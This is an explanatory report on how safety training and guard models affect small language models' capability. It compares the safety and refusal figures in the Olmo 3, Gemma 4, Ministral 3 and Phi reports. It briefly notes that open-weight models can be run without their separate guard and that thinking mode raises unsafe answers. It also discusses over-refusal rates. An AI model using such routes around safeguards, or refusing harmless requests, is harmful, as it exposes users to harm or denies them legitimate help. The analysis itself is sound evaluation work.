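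A second version of the reward also favoured helpfulness and penalized refusals. The refusal rate stayed at about 6%, while the share of answers that WildGuard classified as safe rose from 59% to 97%. But in reasoning mode the model lost 2.1 points on AIME and 4.7 on GPQA. Those tests are too small for a single result to establish these losses, but training a model with a guard, unlike running the guard separately, clearly doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay unchanged.

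### Several checks around one model

Developers can combine a guard with other checks. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) puts four stages around Qwen3-4B. The first screens requests with fixed rules and Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's jailbreak detector. The second classifies the user's intention, and the third looks up supporting documents where needed. The fourth checks the answer for harmful content and signs of invented facts.

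On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the full system blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0% for the model alone. It also blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, up from 1.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 83.75% to 88.75%, but the system may simply have become stricter. On the measure of separation used earlier for the RealSafe-R1 models, the model alone scores about 2.7 and the full system about 2.4. The 2.7 is uncertain because the model alone refused only three harmless prompts, but there is no sign that the extra stages made the system better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

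The input check made the system faster on harmful prompts, while the output check made it slower. On HarmBench's harmful prompts, the full system took an average of 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the unprotected model, because the input check stopped most requests before the model wrote anything. When Zhou and colleagues removed the input check, the average rose to 4.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 when they removed both checks. Part of the output check has the model write several versions of its answer and tests whether they agree. At 13 tokens a second, five versions of a 200-token answer would take over a minute.

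Adding the output check to the input check didn't change how often attacks succeeded on HarmBench. A phone developer worried mainly about plainly harmful requests might therefore leave out the output check, although it also screens for unsupported claims, which HarmBench doesn't test.

### Who can remove the guard

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can run it without the guard. Removing safety training usually takes some fine-tuning or editing of the weights, but avoiding a separate guard takes only a different app. This limits the protection LiteLMGuard can offer. Nakka and colleagues designed it partly for models that an attacker has altered to become harmful after quantization, and it can protect someone who downloads such a model in good faith. They also consider a user who discovers that the model has no restrictions and exploits it, but that user could move the model to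 an unguarded app.

The maker of a phone's operating system has more control. According to Apple's developer documentation, the on-device model it offers to apps is trained to handle sensitive topics, and separate guardrails check requests and answers for material such as self-harm, violence and adult content. An app receives an error when the guardrails block something, and Apple provides a more permissive setting for apps that rework existing text. On Android, Google's small Gemini Nano model runs in a system service called AICore, which Google says also handles safety features. This lets several apps share one model and its checks, so the phone doesn't need a separate guard in memory for each app.

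## How developers of small models report the trade-off

A developer can measure how much safety training reduces its own model's performance better than anyone else can, because it has the training data and every intermediate version of the model, and it can train a helpful-only version for comparison. But the technical reports that developers publish with small models often leave out the figures outsiders would need to calculate this loss.

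### What three recent reports contain

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute. *Ministral 3* (2026) covers models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models from Google. The two smallest, E2B and E4B, come in a compressed format for phones. They have 5 and 8 billion parameters in total but use about 2.3 and 4.5 billion for most of their computation.

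| | Olmo 3, December 2025 | Ministral 3, January 2026 | Gemma 4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability by training stage | After each of three stages | Base and finished models, mostly on different tests | Finished models only |
| Safety results | One score per model and stage | None | In words, without figures |
| Separate false refusal rate | Not in the main results | None | In words, without figures |
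| Results by model size | Capability and safety | Capability | Capability |
| Repeated runs or error bars | 7B scores are averages of three test runs | Several attempts per question on reasoning tests | Only for human ratings of two larger models |
| Scores for a quantized version | No quantized version listed | None | Memory use, but no text benchmarks |
| Where safety comes from | Examples in fine-tuning and preference data | Not discussed | Training, plus safeguards that app developers add |

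None of the three gives capability scores for a finished model and for the same model trained without safety data. Ai2 comes closest.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ai2 trained its ordinary chat models in three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and reinforcement learning on conversation, mathematics and programming. It tested both sizes after each stage. Some of the results follow; PopQA tests factual recall.

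| Test | 7B: SFT → DPO → final | 32B: SFT → DPO → final |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| GPQA | 30.0 → 37.9 → 40.4 | 41.3 → 47.9 → 48.6 |
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

Preference training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on 17 of the 19 capability tests, and the larger model's on 18. The average gain was 7.2 points for the smaller model and 9.9 for the larger. So preference training need not lower a small model's overall capability, though this training was designed to add ability. Many of its pairs combined an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, which trains the model to favor the stronger model's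 answers. Only about 10% of the prompts came from safety datasets.

The clearest loss came in the last stage, when the smaller model's PopQA score fell by 6.6 points, almost a third of its previous value, and the larger model's fell by 3.5. Safety data probably had little to do with this, because Ai2 describes the stage as training on conversation, mathematics and code. The result is also limited evidence that small models forget more easily, because the larger model trained with answers up to twice as long, and a lower score could mean that a model had forgotten facts or only that it had started leaving them out.

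Ai2 measured how much a model's scores vary across repeated runs of the same test. The average standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.2 on MMLU and PopQA. With three runs per stage, a change of less than about 2.4 points on GPQA, or 0.4 on MMLU, could easily be chance variation in the model's answers. The PopQA drop is far too large to be explained by such variation. These figures don't cover chance variation in the choice of questions or in training, and Ai2 gives no equivalent figure for the Safety score. Ai2 also chose among checkpoints partly by their results on these tests, so a version that had lost a lot of ability was less likely to appear in the table.

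### What happened when Ai2 added safety data

Scores from each training stage can't show how much safety data alone reduces performance, because each stage mixes many kinds of examples. About 5% of the prompts in the chat models' fine-tuning came from safety datasets. To choose the mix, Ai2 ran smaller experiments on OLMo 2, its previous generation of models. It trained on 100,000 examples, then trained again with up to 100,000 more examples of one kind added. It did this once for reasoning models and once for ordinary chat models.

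The table shows the capability cost of adding safety data, calculated from Ai2's scores. The averages include a few tests that are not shown.

| Test | Cost, reasoning mix | Cost, chat mix |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| GPQA | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| MATH | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| HumanEval | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| IFEval | −5.2 | 5.7 |
| AlpacaEval | −14.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −1.7 | 2.0 |

The average rises for the reasoning mix and falls for the chat mix. Most of the reasoning mix's apparent gain comes from AlpacaEval, the test of answer quality, probably because the original mix had almost no ordinary conversation and the safety examples supplied some. Without AlpacaEval, its average barely changes. Any loss in mathematics would be hard to detect with the chat mix, because the model scored only 6.6% on MATH to begin with.

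Adding safety examples made both models worse at programming. The chat model solved 15 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, a drop of 9 points, and the reasoning model solved 6 fewer. But Ai2's tables also show drops from other kinds of examples. With examples of precise instruction following, the chat model solved 14 fewer problems and the reasoning model 17 fewer. With multilingual examples, the reasoning model solved 8 fewer. The loss therefore seems to come from adding many examples that aren't code, rather than from safety examples in particular.

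Safety data probably lowers the finished models' scores less than it did in these experiments. Safety examples could make up as much as half of an experimental mix, but they make up 5% or less of the final fine-tuning data. Each result also comes from a single training run, and Ai2's tables for these experiments have no safety column, so we can't tell how much safer the model became as its other scores fell.

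Ai2 used nearly the same share of safety prompts in the first fine-tuning of both sizes of Olmo, 4.0% at 7 billion parameters and 3.8% at 32 billion. Meta gave its smaller Llama 3 model a larger share than its bigger one, so comparing the two Olmo models is fairer in this respect than comparing two finished Llama models.

### What outsiders found in the same models

Because Ai2 released the model from each stage, other researchers could check its safety results. Latif and colleagues gave harmful requests to twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and had an automated judge label the answers. On the SORRY-Bench set, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the chat model after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the finished chat model. On a second set, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%, respectively.

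On AILuminate, the rate of unsafe answers doubled between the first stage and the last, while Ai2's Safety score fell by only 1.9 points. DPO also raised the rate of unsafe answers in Latif and colleagues' tests, but Ai2's score rose slightly. Different prompts and judges could explain these discrepancies. Fewer false refusals could also have offset more violations in Ai2's score, if it rewards models for answering harmless requests. Reporting the two rates separately would show whether this happened.

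The model's MATH score rose by 22 points over the same two stages, so the stages that made it more capable seem to have also undone some of its safety training. Outsiders could see this only because the intermediate versions were public.

### Gemma 4: two sets of results that don't connect

Google reports detailed capability scores for every size of Gemma 4. These are four of the tests, run in thinking mode, where the models reason before they answer.

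| Test | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 89.2 |
| IFEval | 94.6 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 98.9 |

The safety results are in a separate section and have no numbers. Google reports "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models, "minimal policy violations" across all sizes, and that it kept "unjustified refusals low". It tested the models without safety filters, which is the right way to find out what the models themselves have learned.

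Readers can't work out from Google's report how much capability safety training removed. The released E2B scores 60.0 on MMLU-Pro. If a helpful-only version would have scored 66, safety training lowered the score by 6 points, and if it would have scored 60, safety training didn't lower it at all. The report is consistent with both cases. It is also consistent with a large loss in E2B and none in the 31-billion-parameter model, or the reverse. The table shows that the smaller models are less capable, but they would be less capable even without safety training.

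The safety claims are just as hard to compare. A violation rate of 1% or 4% could count as minimal, so the same sentence could describe both E2B and the largest model even if E2B's rate were four times as high. The improvement over earlier models doesn't make the comparison easier, because Google gives no figures for those models in this report.

In the one sentence that addresses the trade-off, Google says that including some examples of hedging and refusal, meant to stop the model inventing facts, improved factual accuracy "without degrading model performance on other metrics". It gives no scores for the comparison. These examples teach the model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, whereas safety training teaches it to decline when the answer could do harm.

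The capability scores and safety results may also come from different modes, because Google doesn't say whether it ran the safety tests in thinking mode. Thinking mode can make a model's answers less safe. When Latif and colleagues switched it on in Qwen3, without changing the weights, unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The increases were smaller at 4 and 8 billion parameters. If Gemma behaves similarly, a developer who turns on thinking mode to get the better mathematics scores would also make the model less safe.

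The scores also don't cover the version most likely to run on a phone. Google's mobile format stores some weights in 4 bits and others in 2, reducing the memory for E2B's weights from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB. Google used quantization-aware training to prepare the models for this compression and reports "minimal impact on quality", but gives no MMLU-Pro, GPQA or refusal results for the compressed models. Chen and colleagues found large increases in harmful answers at 2 bits, though with other methods and older models. Running the same tests on the mobile version would show whether Google has avoided such increases.

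### Mistral and Microsoft

Mistral's report has no safety results, but it does include evidence about how a small model responds to preference training. After reinforcement learning, Mistral trained its reasoning models with an online form of DPO, in which the model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. This clearly improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on public tests of conversation. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve significantly on those tests, but it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations, so the company released that version. The published comparison covers only conversation, so it doesn't show whether any of the models got worse at mathematics.

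The smallest model was also harder to train. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples made it "brittle", and it often repeated itself or never stopped writing. Mistral fixed this by training it to match the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model. The company also found the 3-billion-parameter base model more sensitive to fine-tuning settings than the larger ones. These findings support the idea that fewer training recipes work well on a very small model, though they don't concern refusals. Mistral's three reasoning models didn't all go through the same training, so differences between them can't be attributed to size alone.

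Mistral's way of scoring the reasoning models could hide a loss. On most reasoning tests it reports pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, it has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If training reduces its success rate to 20%, that chance is still 97.2%. The success rate for someone who asks once falls by 10 points, but the published score falls by only 2.5. Mistral chose pass@16 to reduce random variation, which it does, but averaging the 16 attempts would also have done this without hiding the loss.

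Microsoft reports more about safety. For its small model Phi-4-Mini, *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) has separate tables for harmful answers to plain requests, harmful answers to jailbreaks, and refusals on XSTest. Each table includes competitors of similar size, such as Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, so readers can see whether a model avoids harmful answers by refusing too much. The tables compare finished models, so they can't show what any of them lost through safety training.

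Microsoft's earlier *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) came close to a proper comparison. It shows how often phi-3-mini gave harmful answers before and after safety alignment, according to the company's red team (staff who try to make the model misbehave). The developers evidently kept a version from before alignment, so running the usual capability tests on both versions would have shown how much alignment reduced the model's capabilities. They also used the same safety datasets, with slightly more examples, for the larger Phi-3 models, so repeating the comparison at each size would have been a fairly good test of whether the loss depends on model size.

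*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) is a candid report from a much smaller project on a one-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. It describes three failed attempts to make the model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one of them, the model learned to rank the preferred answers above the rejected ones almost perfectly, but the answers it wrote didn't change at all. Judged by its training statistics alone, this attempt would have looked like a success. The project eventually turned to supervised safety training, and the report acknowledges that some of its measurements came from before that stage and weren't repeated on the final model.

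### Why the figures are missing

One explanation is that developers often have no version of the model from just before safety training. Ai2 put safety examples into both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Microsoft also added safety data to the third phase of training for its 15-billion-parameter model, according to *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026). To get a baseline, a developer would have to train a second model without those examples and decide whether to replace them with other data or shorten the training.

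Running a control can be expensive. Ai2 spent about nine days on the post-training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a cluster of 1,024 graphics cards. At the $2 per card per hour that Ai2 uses for its own estimates, that comes to about $440,000. But this includes trying many settings, which a control wouldn't need, and the same experiment on a small model would cost far less. Ai2 was already running small experiments with and without safety data to choose its data mix, and adding a safety score and a few repeated runs to those would have cost even less.

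Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out violation and false refusal rates. Google's Gemma 4 report includes speech recognition scores in 12 languages, and adding both rates for each model would take two table rows. Competition probably matters more. These reports help advertise a model, and a company that publishes a high false refusal rate gives rivals an easy comparison to quote. Ai2's 7-billion-parameter chat model has a lower Safety score than its OLMo 2 predecessor, 87.6 against 91.1, and Ai2 printed both in the same table. Ai2 may find this easier because it released the models partly for others to study, whereas a company selling a product has less reason to publish an unfavorable comparison.

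Some model developers also think that safety should be handled across the whole application. Google recommends a "system-level approach", in which app developers choose safeguards to suit their users. This is reasonable for a model that might be used in both a children's game and a tool for doctors, and on many phones the platform adds its own checks. But to choose those safeguards, app developers need to know how often the model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, which is a good reason to publish both rates.

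### Comparing base and instruct releases

Without these figures, outsiders often compare a developer's base model with its instruct model. The difference combines two effects:

base score − instruct score = loss from safety data − gain from all other post-training

Outsiders can measure the left side but neither term on the right, so the score could rise even if safety data caused a large loss. A fall in the score is more informative because it shows that something in post-training reduced measured performance, but the cause could be any part of the training or just a change in how the model writes its answers.

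Mistral's MATH scores rise from base to instruct, from 60.1 to 83.0 at 3 billion parameters, from 62.6 to 87.6 at 8 billion, and from 67.6 to 90.4 at 14 billion. The gains show no consistent effect of size, since the 8-billion-parameter model gained 25 points and the smaller and larger models gained about 23 each. Even the individual gains aren't reliable, because Mistral tested the base models with two worked examples in the prompt and reports the instruct scores under a different setting.

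The measured effect of post-training can also depend on which finished model the reader compares with the base model. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model scores 66.9 on MMLU, while its final chat model scores 69.1 and its final reasoning model 77.8, apparent gains of about 2 and 11 points. Part of each gain may come from how the test was run, because the finished models reason before answering its questions and Ai2 evaluated the base model with a separate set of procedures.

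Comparing two later stages can also mislead. Ai2 began training the chat model from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. Between that checkpoint and the chat model's own SFT checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter model's Safety score rose from 65.8 to 89.5, and its MATH score fell from 94.4 to 65.1. The 29-point drop in MATH is weak evidence that safety training hurt the model's mathematics, because Ai2 had deliberately taught the model to stop writing out long chains of thought, which help a great deal in mathematics, and only about one training example in twenty concerned safety.

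A base model isn't a clean starting point either, because developers now do some of the work of post-training earlier:

- Ai2 put instruction data and reasoning examples into the later part of pretraining, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A further stage, to help the model handle long texts, lowered it to 54.4. Both changes happened before any chat training.
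- Google filters Gemma's pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely, so some of the effect of its safety policy is already in the base model.
- Mistral found that small models learn more mathematics in pretraining if they copy a teacher that has already been through post-training. A base model made in this way inherits some of the teacher's later training.

Comparing base and instruct models won't reveal any capability lost to safety data in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of a model received different data at the end of pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and DPO. The copy trained on safety data ended up slightly less capable than the others, but it lost almost no further capability during DPO.

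Developers don't always release a base model for comparison. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released one for Qwen3-32B. When one is available, testing both versions under the same conditions should at least remove some of the false losses and gains, though it won't separate the two terms in the equation.

Olmo 3 allows a much better experiment, because Ai2 has released its training data, code and models. Another group could retrain the 7-billion-parameter model without the safety examples and compare the two versions after each stage. The group would also need to repeat the reasoning model's fine-tuning, because the chat model starts from the fine-tuned model and that fine-tuning includes about 90,000 safety prompts of its own. This would give outsiders a helpful-only version of a current small model, made with its developer's own recipe.
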